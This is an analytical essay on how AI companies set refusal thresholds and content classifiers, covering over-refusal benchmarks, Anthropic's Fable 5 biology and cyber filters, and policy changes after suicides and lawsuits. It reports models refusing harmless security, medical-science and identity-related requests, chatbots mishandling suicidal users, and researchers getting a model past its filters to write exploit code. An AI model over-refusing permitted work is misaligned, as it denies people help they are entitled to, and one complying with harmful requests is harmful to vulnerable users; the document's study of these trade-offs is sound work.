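GPT-5 refused fewer harmless requests and answered fewer harmful ones than Phi-4, so it must be better at telling the two apart. The change from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 looks more like a higher threshold for refusing, since over-refusal fell by 29 percentage points and unsafe answers rose by 6. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many borderline requests are harmful. If a refusal costs $1 and a harmful answer costs $99, Claude 4.5 does better as long as fewer than about 4.6% of borderline requests are harmful.

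The two errors tend to move in opposite directions in this table, and did so even more clearly in OR-Bench. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation between the two error rates (−0.03). Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless requests and answered 12% of harmful ones unsafely. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found almost no correlation among 72 models that were giving orders to a healthcare robot.

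These results are compatible because a comparison across models reflects differences in both threshold and accuracy. A company with a very high over-refusal rate may have chosen to be cautious, or may just have a poor classifier.

### Violence, sex, self-harm and hate

OR-Bench compares refusals across subjects in the most detail, although the models tested date from 2024. The table shows the share of its hardest harmless requests that four of those models refused.

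| Subject | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 23% | 46% | 5% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 21% | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Violence | 17% | 49% | 6% | 7% |
| Illegal activity | 14% | 44% | 5% | 10% |
| Hate | 9% | 61% | 7% | 8% |
| Sexual content | 2% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

All four models refused sexual requests least. Three refused self-harm requests most or second most, as the two-share model would predict if companies feared being blamed for suicides. But Claude's refusal rate for self-harm requests was well below average, and all four models predate the main lawsuits over suicide. The order could also reflect how the requests were written. If the rewriting made the sexual requests plainly innocent but left the self-harm ones ambiguous, models would refuse more self-harm requests regardless of what each error cost the company.

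Recent models usually refuse harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful requests covering 14 kinds of harm. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partly another 4%. None of the requests was meant to be harmless, so these figures measure under-blocking, not over-refusal.

### Politics

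Political questions give better evidence that companies choose different thresholds, because a model can easily recognise a question about abortion. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six companies, assigning the user's politics at random. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT engaged with everyone and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. All six systems agreed with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy, not a lack of ability. A political answer may anger many customers while doing little harm, which would give a company a reason to be too cautious.

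Refusal rates for smaller, cheaper models also differ between companies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models a short biography of the user before a political request. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. But models from a single company can differ just as much. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test about international conflicts, included two OpenAI models that anyone can download. The larger one refused 21% of requests and the smaller one 0.7%. That gap is hard to explain by OpenAI's share of the costs of AI harms and over-blocking.

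Government pressure seems to explain some refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models from July to September 2025. The model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had an overall refusal rate of 2.5% in English, between those of OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%), but its refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. A Chinese company can expect trouble with the government if its model answers such questions, but not if it refuses.

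### Computer security and personal data

Computer security is a hard subject for any classifier because defenders and attackers use the same words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that students had made while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers that gave only generic guidance as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 44% of requests for help hardening a system against attack and 34% of those for analysing malicious software, but none of those for reading activity logs.

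The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of permission from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission too, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

Whether a model reveals personal data can depend on how the request is worded. Deniz and colleagues gave models legal and medical documents containing invented personal details and tried to extract them. GPT-5 never revealed the details when the request looked like a database query, but did so 93% of the time when asked to paraphrase the document. No model withheld the details in more than 54% of all attempts. Some of these answers would be harmless, since a clinic's own staff may need to reword a patient's record. But the contrast suggests that the models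 responded more to the form of the request than to the damage an answer could do.

### Medical answers as a test of the theory

Most models almost never refuse medical questions, though liability looks like it should make companies cautious about them. A wrong answer can injure the person who asked, who knows where the answer came from and may be able to sue for negligence.

*HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 medical answers, even to questions that could be hazardous. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test with 610 conversations about mental health, 18 of 20 models never refused. Claude Opus 5 refused in ten conversations, mostly about psychiatric drugs or from users who wrote as clinicians,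 and Claude Fable 5 refused in three.

These tests count only outright refusals, so they miss answers too vague to use. They also contain mostly ordinary questions. When researchers choose medical questions near the safety boundary, models do refuse some safe ones, according to earlier work cited in *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026).

Companies have also largely stopped attaching warnings to medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on the same 500 medical questions, three times each. It measured how often answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

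The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the average for a given year depends on which models it includes. Among 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so models may have replaced disclaimers with that advice. Still, the decline for text questions is too large and widespread for these choices to explain fully.

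Their results for medical images are less clear. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but also that Gemini 2.0 Flash attached one to 27% of mammograms and 69% of chest X-rays. A simple average of their figures for the four 2025 models is about 10%, rather than 1.05%.

A disclaimer costs a company far less than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, and the disclaimer might help the company in court. A company that was very worried about medical lawsuits would probably have kept its disclaimers, so companies may bear only a small share of the harm from ordinary medical answers. The main lawsuits over chatbots and health concern suicide and delusions, not wrong advice about a rash or a blood test. Companies may also lose customers if they refuse medical questions.

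The evidence counts against the simple prediction that companies will refuse whenever a wrong answer could lead to a lawsuit. It doesn't show that the companies are too lax, because a planner would also refuse less as models became more accurate and their answers less likely to injure anyone. For images, Sharma and colleagues found that the models with the most accurate diagnoses gave the fewest disclaimers.

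The main exception is a model that refused requests about biomedical science. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, along with two older Claude models and GPT-5.

| Test | Fable 5 refused | Each of the other three refused |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 17.4% | 0.4% or less |
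| Questions about research papers (PubMedQA) | 20.0% | None |
| Specialist exam questions (MedXpertQA) | 12.4% | 0.3% or less |
| Diagnosing rare diseases from symptoms (RareBench) | 99.4% | None |

The refused questions weren't especially difficult. Of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly. Anthropic had said flagged questions would go to an older model, but in these tests users got no answer.

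Fable 5 mainly refused questions about science rather than requests for patient advice. In the licensing exam, 92% of its refusals came from the part on basic science, which made up only 45% of the questions it answered. Its three refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* also concerned the science of diseases such as Alzheimer's. The likely reason is Anthropic's filter against biological weapons, although the rare-disease refusals don't fit this pattern. If so, the company was far more cautious about a remote catastrophe than about everyday medical mistakes for which patients might sue. A planner would be too, because a catastrophe would do far more damage. But a list of a patient's symptoms is very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so refusing 99% of such requests looks like a classification error rather than a sensible threshold.

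### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

An average refusal rate can be low even when a few users are refused often. If a chatbot refuses 30% of requests from one user in 100 and 0.1% of everyone else's, its average is only 0.4%. Security staff, biologists and doctors are more likely than most users to be refused often, because their ordinary work involves dangerous subjects. If they are a small share of customers, losing them will hardly affect a company's revenue unless their employers hold large contracts.

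Models may also refuse harmless requests because they mention a particular group. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless requests that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Although the models were strict about some groups, they were often worse at blocking abuse of disabled people.

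*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem in a newer model. GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral requests in English, mostly about race or ethnicity, but none of the same requests in Swahili. This suggests it was responding to particular English words. But in *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of medical questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, and none in English.

The evidence on dialect is also mixed. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research showing that software for detecting harmful content flags African American English disproportionately. In their own experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused more requests when users said they were Black. But refusals fell almost to zero when the instructions were in African American or Singaporean English and did not state the user's identity. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect themselves, adding a few typical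 features to one sentence, so real speakers might get different results. Answers to the dialect instructions were also more negative in tone, particularly on politics and religion. Dialect speakers may face less over-blocking but more under-blocking.

The evidence on sexual minorities concerns content filters more than chatbots. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, cites earlier findings that automated moderation disproportionately flags language about them. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four participants examined a filter for sexual images and argued that it would remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people whatever the context. They were assessing a scenario, so their concerns don't show how often such errors occur.

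People with less education may also get fewer answers. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier test in which researchers added short biographies to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B withheld information more often when the biography suggested that the user had little schooling, spoke poor English or came from outside the United States. The questions were the same for everyone, so riskier subjects can't explain the difference.

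## How AI companies set filters for biological and cyber misuse

Claude Fable 5's refusals of biomedical questions were largely deliberate. Anthropic has published its reasons, its later changes to the filters and some of the results, so outsiders can follow one company's thresholds through most of 2026.

### Blocking almost all of biology

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer filters, was for a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Classifiers checked every request to Fable 5, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any that they flagged. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic reported that the older model answered requests in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that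 the filters were "stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Dangerous and useful work are also hard to tell apart in biology. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

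Fable 5 refused nearly every rare-disease question in the test by Okonkwo and colleagues. Given the explanation above, the filter was probably working as Anthropic had set it, although the refusals look like a malfunction when considered alone.

### The safety margin

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for content that is very likely harmless but that it blocks anyway. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

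If a classifier's scores are calibrated, the expected-cost rule needs no safety margin, because the threshold already reflects both costs. But attackers disguise their requests, which can make the scores too low. Suppose the right threshold is 1% but the classifier sometimes underestimates the risk tenfold. To catch nearly every request whose true risk is above 1%, the company has to block everything that scores above 0.1%. A more accurate classifier would need a smaller margin.

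Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that blocking a margin of harmless material is also useful because someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only that material.

Anthropic later published a list of the cybersecurity tasks that it meant Fable 5 to block or allow.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
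| High-risk dual use | Simulated attacks to test a client's defences | Blocked until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Many allowed, but "a large fraction" blocked |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing activity logs | Meant to be allowed, though some fall in the margin |

### What a fallback does to the cost of a mistake

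Suppose that Fable 5's answer to a harmless question is worth $1 and Opus 4.8's is worth 80 cents. A mistaken refusal then costs the user $1, while a mistaken fallback to Opus 4.8 costs 20 cents. If a harmful answer from Fable 5 would do $99 of damage and Opus 4.8 would give no dangerous help, switching from refusals to fallbacks lowers the planner's threshold from 1% to 0.2%. A company that makes this switch should therefore block more requests. If Opus 4.8's answer would do half as much damage as Fable 5's, a fallback would prevent less harm, and the threshold would be about 0.4%.

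Independent tests give some idea of how many correct answers a fallback recovers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, scored Fable 5 with and without fallback answers from Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Fable 5 with fallbacks scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. So Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5's filters had blocked them. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks set off the filters.

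A fallback seems to recover less on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, the filters intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that Opus 4.8 took over, although the interrupted tasks may also have been harder. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* provides a cleaner comparison for the next version. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on a coding test, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with less strict filters, scored 60.9%. The difference in filters probably accounts for most of the gap.

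The effect of a mistake also depends on how people use the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically switch flagged requests to an Opus model. Developers who connect their software to the model have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, flagged requests get no answer. This may be why Okonkwo and colleagues saw refusals but no fallbacks.

A false alarm can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so an attached document can trigger the switch even when the question is innocent.

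### Why the filters became less strict

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If half of a user's fallbacks concerned biology and the rest did not change, that user's total would fall by about 42.5%. Developers mostly write code, so the cybersecurity filter probably caused most of their fallbacks, and the update would have helped them less.

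Anthropic attributed the 85% improvement to a classifier that better separates harmless requests from risky ones. The company said the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement didn't include detection rates from before and after the change. Without those rates, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from greater accuracy and how much from a higher threshold.

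Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to catch that kind of request, which is a narrower definition than a user might use. Drug design, virology and toxicology remain on the list of subjects to block, so a chemist working on a new medicine can lose access to Fable 5 without the company counting the block as an error.

Anthropic then relaxed its cyber filter in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Users of its coding tool could expect the filter to intervene about 60% less often per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still not in compiled programs, the files that run on a computer. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so this distinction helps to separate them even when neither states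 a purpose.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. This is consistent with the expected-cost rule, since a more capable model can do more damage. The classifiers triggered less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but more often than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic reports that they caught essentially all the harmful examples in its test and resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's did. The September change is therefore better evidence of greater accuracy than the August one, although Anthropic wrote the tests.

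Anthropic's cyber filter works in two stages. A detector that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything related to hacking to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. The platform Grimmelmann and Zhang describe could avoid removing lawful posts by investigating them, but this was often too expensive. Anthropic reduces the expense by closely examining only a small part of its traffic.

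Almost all of Fable's over-blocking seems to come from these added filters. With them switched off, Fable 5.1 refused none of a set of harmless but sensitive requests sent through the developer interface. It refused 0.34% on Claude.ai, the consumer service, where Anthropic gives the model standing safety instructions. Those instructions raised the share of harmful requests handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%. If a refusal costs $1 and a harmful answer costs $99, the instructions are worthwhile when more than about one sensitive request in 1,400 is harmful.

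In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. The company says its safeguards are as strong as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

### Looser thresholds for verified experts

A company that knows who is asking can set a different filter threshold for each group of users. Suppose that 2% of the anonymous users who ask a question about viruses intend harm, compared with 0.01% of the verified researchers who ask it. A planner who blocks a group when more than 1% of its members intend harm would block the anonymous users and answer the researchers.

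Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists and a Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Biologists had to wait to join theirs. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join a programme within weeks. In August it said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. By September it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it had recently expanded both programmes. Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and several less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

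Verification also burdens users. In ./techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in a product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, but a filter then stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any special protection from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Security researchers had similarly complained that even simple tasks such as analysing code set off Fable 5's filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*.

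Data retention deterred some evaluators too. Anthropic required Fable 5's customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, partly to detect attacks and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because retention would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has since allowed eligible businesses to use Fable 5.1 without retention.

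The engineer eventually fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Attackers can use such models too, without applying for access. Anthropic accepts in principle that blocking help available elsewhere prevents little harm. It aims to block Fable 5's help only with finding software flaws that other widely available models could not find, but its safety margin also blocks help with finding some easier ones.

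### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic changed its billing rules for blocked requests during the year. Under an early version of its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic did not charge for requests that Fable 5 blocked before writing anything, or count them towards a customer's usage limits. Under the current version, these requests do count towards the limits, and whether the customer pays depends on the reason for the block.

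| Reason for the block | Charge if the model has written nothing |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

Under both versions, customers pay for what the model has already read and written if a filter interrupts it partway through an answer.

Fable 5's launch price was $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a customer pays less than half a cent for a blocked question of 400 tokens and $1 for a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of research papers attached. If an Opus model then answers, the customer pays for that too, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing.

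Anthropic says it introduced the charge for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to defeat its filters, and the charge makes repeated attempts more expensive. It also lowers b, the company's share of the lost value. Suppose a mistaken block costs the user $1 and costs Anthropic 20 cents in lost future business. If Anthropic earns 4 cents in profit from the blocked request, its loss falls to 16 cents and b falls from 0.2 to 0.16, unless the charge itself drives customers away.

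Anthropic limits this effect by charging for blocked requests only in categories where it measures few false positives. But it doesn't count a block as a false positive if it intended to block the request, so a biologist who asks for help with a harmless drug design may still have to pay.

### A government order made the cyber filter stricter

Three days after the June launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

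When Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model tested, including one of Anthropic's own small, cheap models, could write the same demonstration. This evidence suggests that blocking the behaviour would have prevented almost no harm. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

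Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report. Even so, the damage the code could do hardly explains the company's response. The threat of losing all sales of a model can justify a filter that the danger alone would not justify. In the two-share model, the government had raised h for these requests far above the actual harm.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating methods of bypassing filters. A method that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools would score zero. If governments adopted such a scale, companies would have less reason to block harmless work after an alarming report about a minor bypass.

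### Why was a company with limited liability so strict?

In theory, limited liability makes a company too lax about catastrophes. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. If a biological attack did $10 trillion of damage, the company could bear at most about 10% of it.

Yet a company can be too lax by the planner's standard and still block nearly every question about dangerous biology. Suppose that one harmful answer in a million leads to such an attack, so the average damage per harmful answer is $10 million. If a mistaken fallback costs a user 20 cents, a planner would block any request with more than a one in 50 million chance of being harmful. A company that bore 10% of the harm and half the user's loss would set its threshold at one in ten million. This is five times too high, but the company would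 still block almost all such questions, so strict biology filters don't refute the theory.

Anthropic's concern about catastrophe may be sincere. In April it had given an earlier model of this class only to selected organisations, forgoing sales to everyone else. But the broad filters also let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 to programmers and office workers weeks or months earlier than a precise filter would have, so a company that cared only about revenue might have preferred them to a delay. Such a company would still have needed a reason to add the filters at all, such as fear of regulators or of a scandal.

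Anthropic could lose customers and staff if its reputation were damaged, even if no court held it liable. That risk gives the company a good reason to prevent smaller incidents, such as a cyberattack that investigators trace to Claude. But the risk to its reputation can't fully replace liability for a catastrophe, because a company that loses all its customers has lost no more than its own value.

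Fallbacks let Anthropic keep its filters strict at little cost to its business. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and most of the affected users still got an answer. If Anthropic was responding to lost business, we would expect it to relax the filters first where they annoyed the most customers. It did this, relaxing them for everyday health questions in August and for programmers in September, while most professional biologists were still waiting for access. But drug design is also more dangerous than interpreting a blood test, so a planner might have chosen the same order.

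Self-interest is a stronger explanation for the filters that stop rivals from copying or catching up with Claude. Anthropic argues that distillation is dangerous because a copied model may lack safeguards. A copy also takes business from Anthropic, though people who use the copy may benefit from lower prices. If a copy costs Anthropic $10 million in profit and does $2 million of net damage to society, h is 5, and the company will be too cautious even if it bears the whole loss from over-blocking.

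At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. The developer Simon Willison describes a "huge outcry" when people found this policy in the model's technical documentation. Within two days Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but thought the restriction should be dropped entirely. While the restriction was hidden, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model or the filter had caused it, so Anthropic would have lost little business from the filter's mistakes. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, so users can notice an error, complain or take their work elsewhere.

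## How AI companies changed limits after deaths, lawsuits and scandals

Anthropic made its biology filter strict before any known attack, while other AI companies have changed a limit only after a death, a lawsuit or a scandal. Their reactions give some idea of which costs matter to a firm, if we know who suffered the harm, how much it hurt the firm, and who lost out when the limit changed.

### Suicide: from refusing to staying in the conversation

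Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the case the first of its kind against the company. According to Fortune (2025), Raine mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, so the failure lay partly in how OpenAI's systems responded to messages they had flagged.

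OpenAI had changed its rules on self-harm conversations before Raine's death. In 2022 it instructed its model to refuse them. By May 2024 it instructed the model not to "change or quit the conversation" and never to encourage or enable self-harm, TIME reports. In an amended complaint, Raine's family alleged that OpenAI weakened the rules again two months before he died (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025)).

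The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to keep people using the product. If so, conversations with people at risk were bringing in revenue or loyalty, which is r in the two-share model. There is also a respectable reason to relax them, which is that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person more isolated. The expected-cost rule leaves this harm out because it assumes that blocking a harmful conversation costs nothing. Suppose that a bad answer does $1,000 of damage, a refusal does $300 and a careful answer does $100. The right rule then depends on how reliably the model gives the careful answer, which the family says it failed to do.

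The parents asked for mandatory age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents sued. It later began estimating users' ages instead of checking everyone's. Its policy for people in distress is still to calm the conversation and direct them to help.

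OpenAI had meanwhile made ChatGPT stricter for everyone. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* quotes him acknowledging that this made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health ...". He said new tools would let OpenAI safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

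Altman said the restrictions had burdened healthy users, an admission companies rarely make so plainly. He gave no figures, so we can't tell whether the burden on those users outweighed the benefit to others. The Raines filed their amended complaint eight days after his statement. Their view that earlier rules had failed their son is compatible with Altman's, because the two views concern different people and different versions of ChatGPT.

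### Guessing who is under 18

A company that knows a user's age can be strict with children without restricting adults. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages automatically from signals such as the age of the account, when they are active, what they talk about and the age they give. According to *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025), the company had already decided that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version when it could not confidently confirm a user's age, and that adults could then prove theirs.

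The under-18 version resembles Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model because a misclassified adult still gets most answers. If treating an adult as a teenager costs $1 and treating a teenager as an adult costs $9, the planner's threshold is a 10% chance that the user is under 18. A low threshold can therefore be sensible even though most users just above it are adults.

Age-prediction errors can still affect millions of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time and that ChatGPT had 100 million underage users a week, which implies about 12 million misclassified minors. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them are adults and the system wrongly restricts 5%, a rate chosen only for illustration, 45 million adults would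 get the teenage version.

OpenAI leaves most of the work of correcting the mistake to those adults, who can confirm their age through a verification company called Persona. In Grimmelmann and Zhang's model, by contrast, the platform pays to investigate a doubtful post. Adults who would rather not verify their age lose access to some answers, but OpenAI loses almost nothing unless they also cancel a subscription.

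OpenAI could avoid the whole problem by excluding teenagers, but they would then lose the benefits of using ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. It compares making them wait until 18 to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. OpenAI also has a commercial reason for this view, since teenagers may become paying adults, but a ban would still deprive teenagers of something useful.

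### The adult mode that never launched

Altman's October 2025 announcement also promised erotica for verified adults from December. There was some demand for it. Nolan cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest in which AI platforms for adult content grew from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year as a share of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans had dominated. OpenAI postponed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it still had no launch date.

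The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons for the decision. Models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and when engineers used sexual material, they also got illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. One adviser feared creating a "sexy suicide coach", and the company's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

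The investors' question is close to the two-share model. They weighed the revenue OpenAI would lose by refusing against the damage a scandal would do to the company. This comparison included adult users' pleasure only to the extent that they would pay for it, and harm to children and lonely adults only to the extent that it would also hurt the company. OpenAI had good reason to think some of that harm would, because that same week it listed the lawsuits over deaths among the main risks to its business.

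OpenAI was not necessarily too cautious, since a planner might also have refused to launch a product that could produce illegal material and whose age filter failed about one time in ten. Much of the demand will probably go to smaller companies with less to lose from lawsuits or bad press. Those companies may check ages less carefully, in which case OpenAI's decision will have protected fewer minors than its user numbers suggest.

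### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI had faced the *Garcia* lawsuit over a teenager's suicide since October 2024, ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its AI characters for everyone under 18. By then a judge had let most of the *Garcia* claims proceed, other families had sued, and politicians were proposing to ban AI companions for minors.

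This change was much blunter than OpenAI's because it removed the product's main feature for every teenager, including those who used it to write stories or practise a language. Minors were less than a tenth of users, according to Character.AI, so losing them would cost it little compared with another wrongful death suit. A firm facing a small b and a rapidly growing h would make this choice. But a planner might have made it too if the company could not reliably tell which teenagers were in danger.

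In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document, approved by legal, policy and engineering staff, that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called those passages a mistake, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to refer them to expert help instead.

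Meta could have removed the romantic passages at any time. Removing them had almost no effect on legitimate users, so Meta did not need to weigh the risk of harm against the risk of over-blocking. The rule on suicide is a harder case because some teenagers who want to talk about it will not call a helpline, and if a chatbot changes the subject, they may not try anything else.

### When to tell the police

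In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a resident of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. Company leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026), which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the debate. OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

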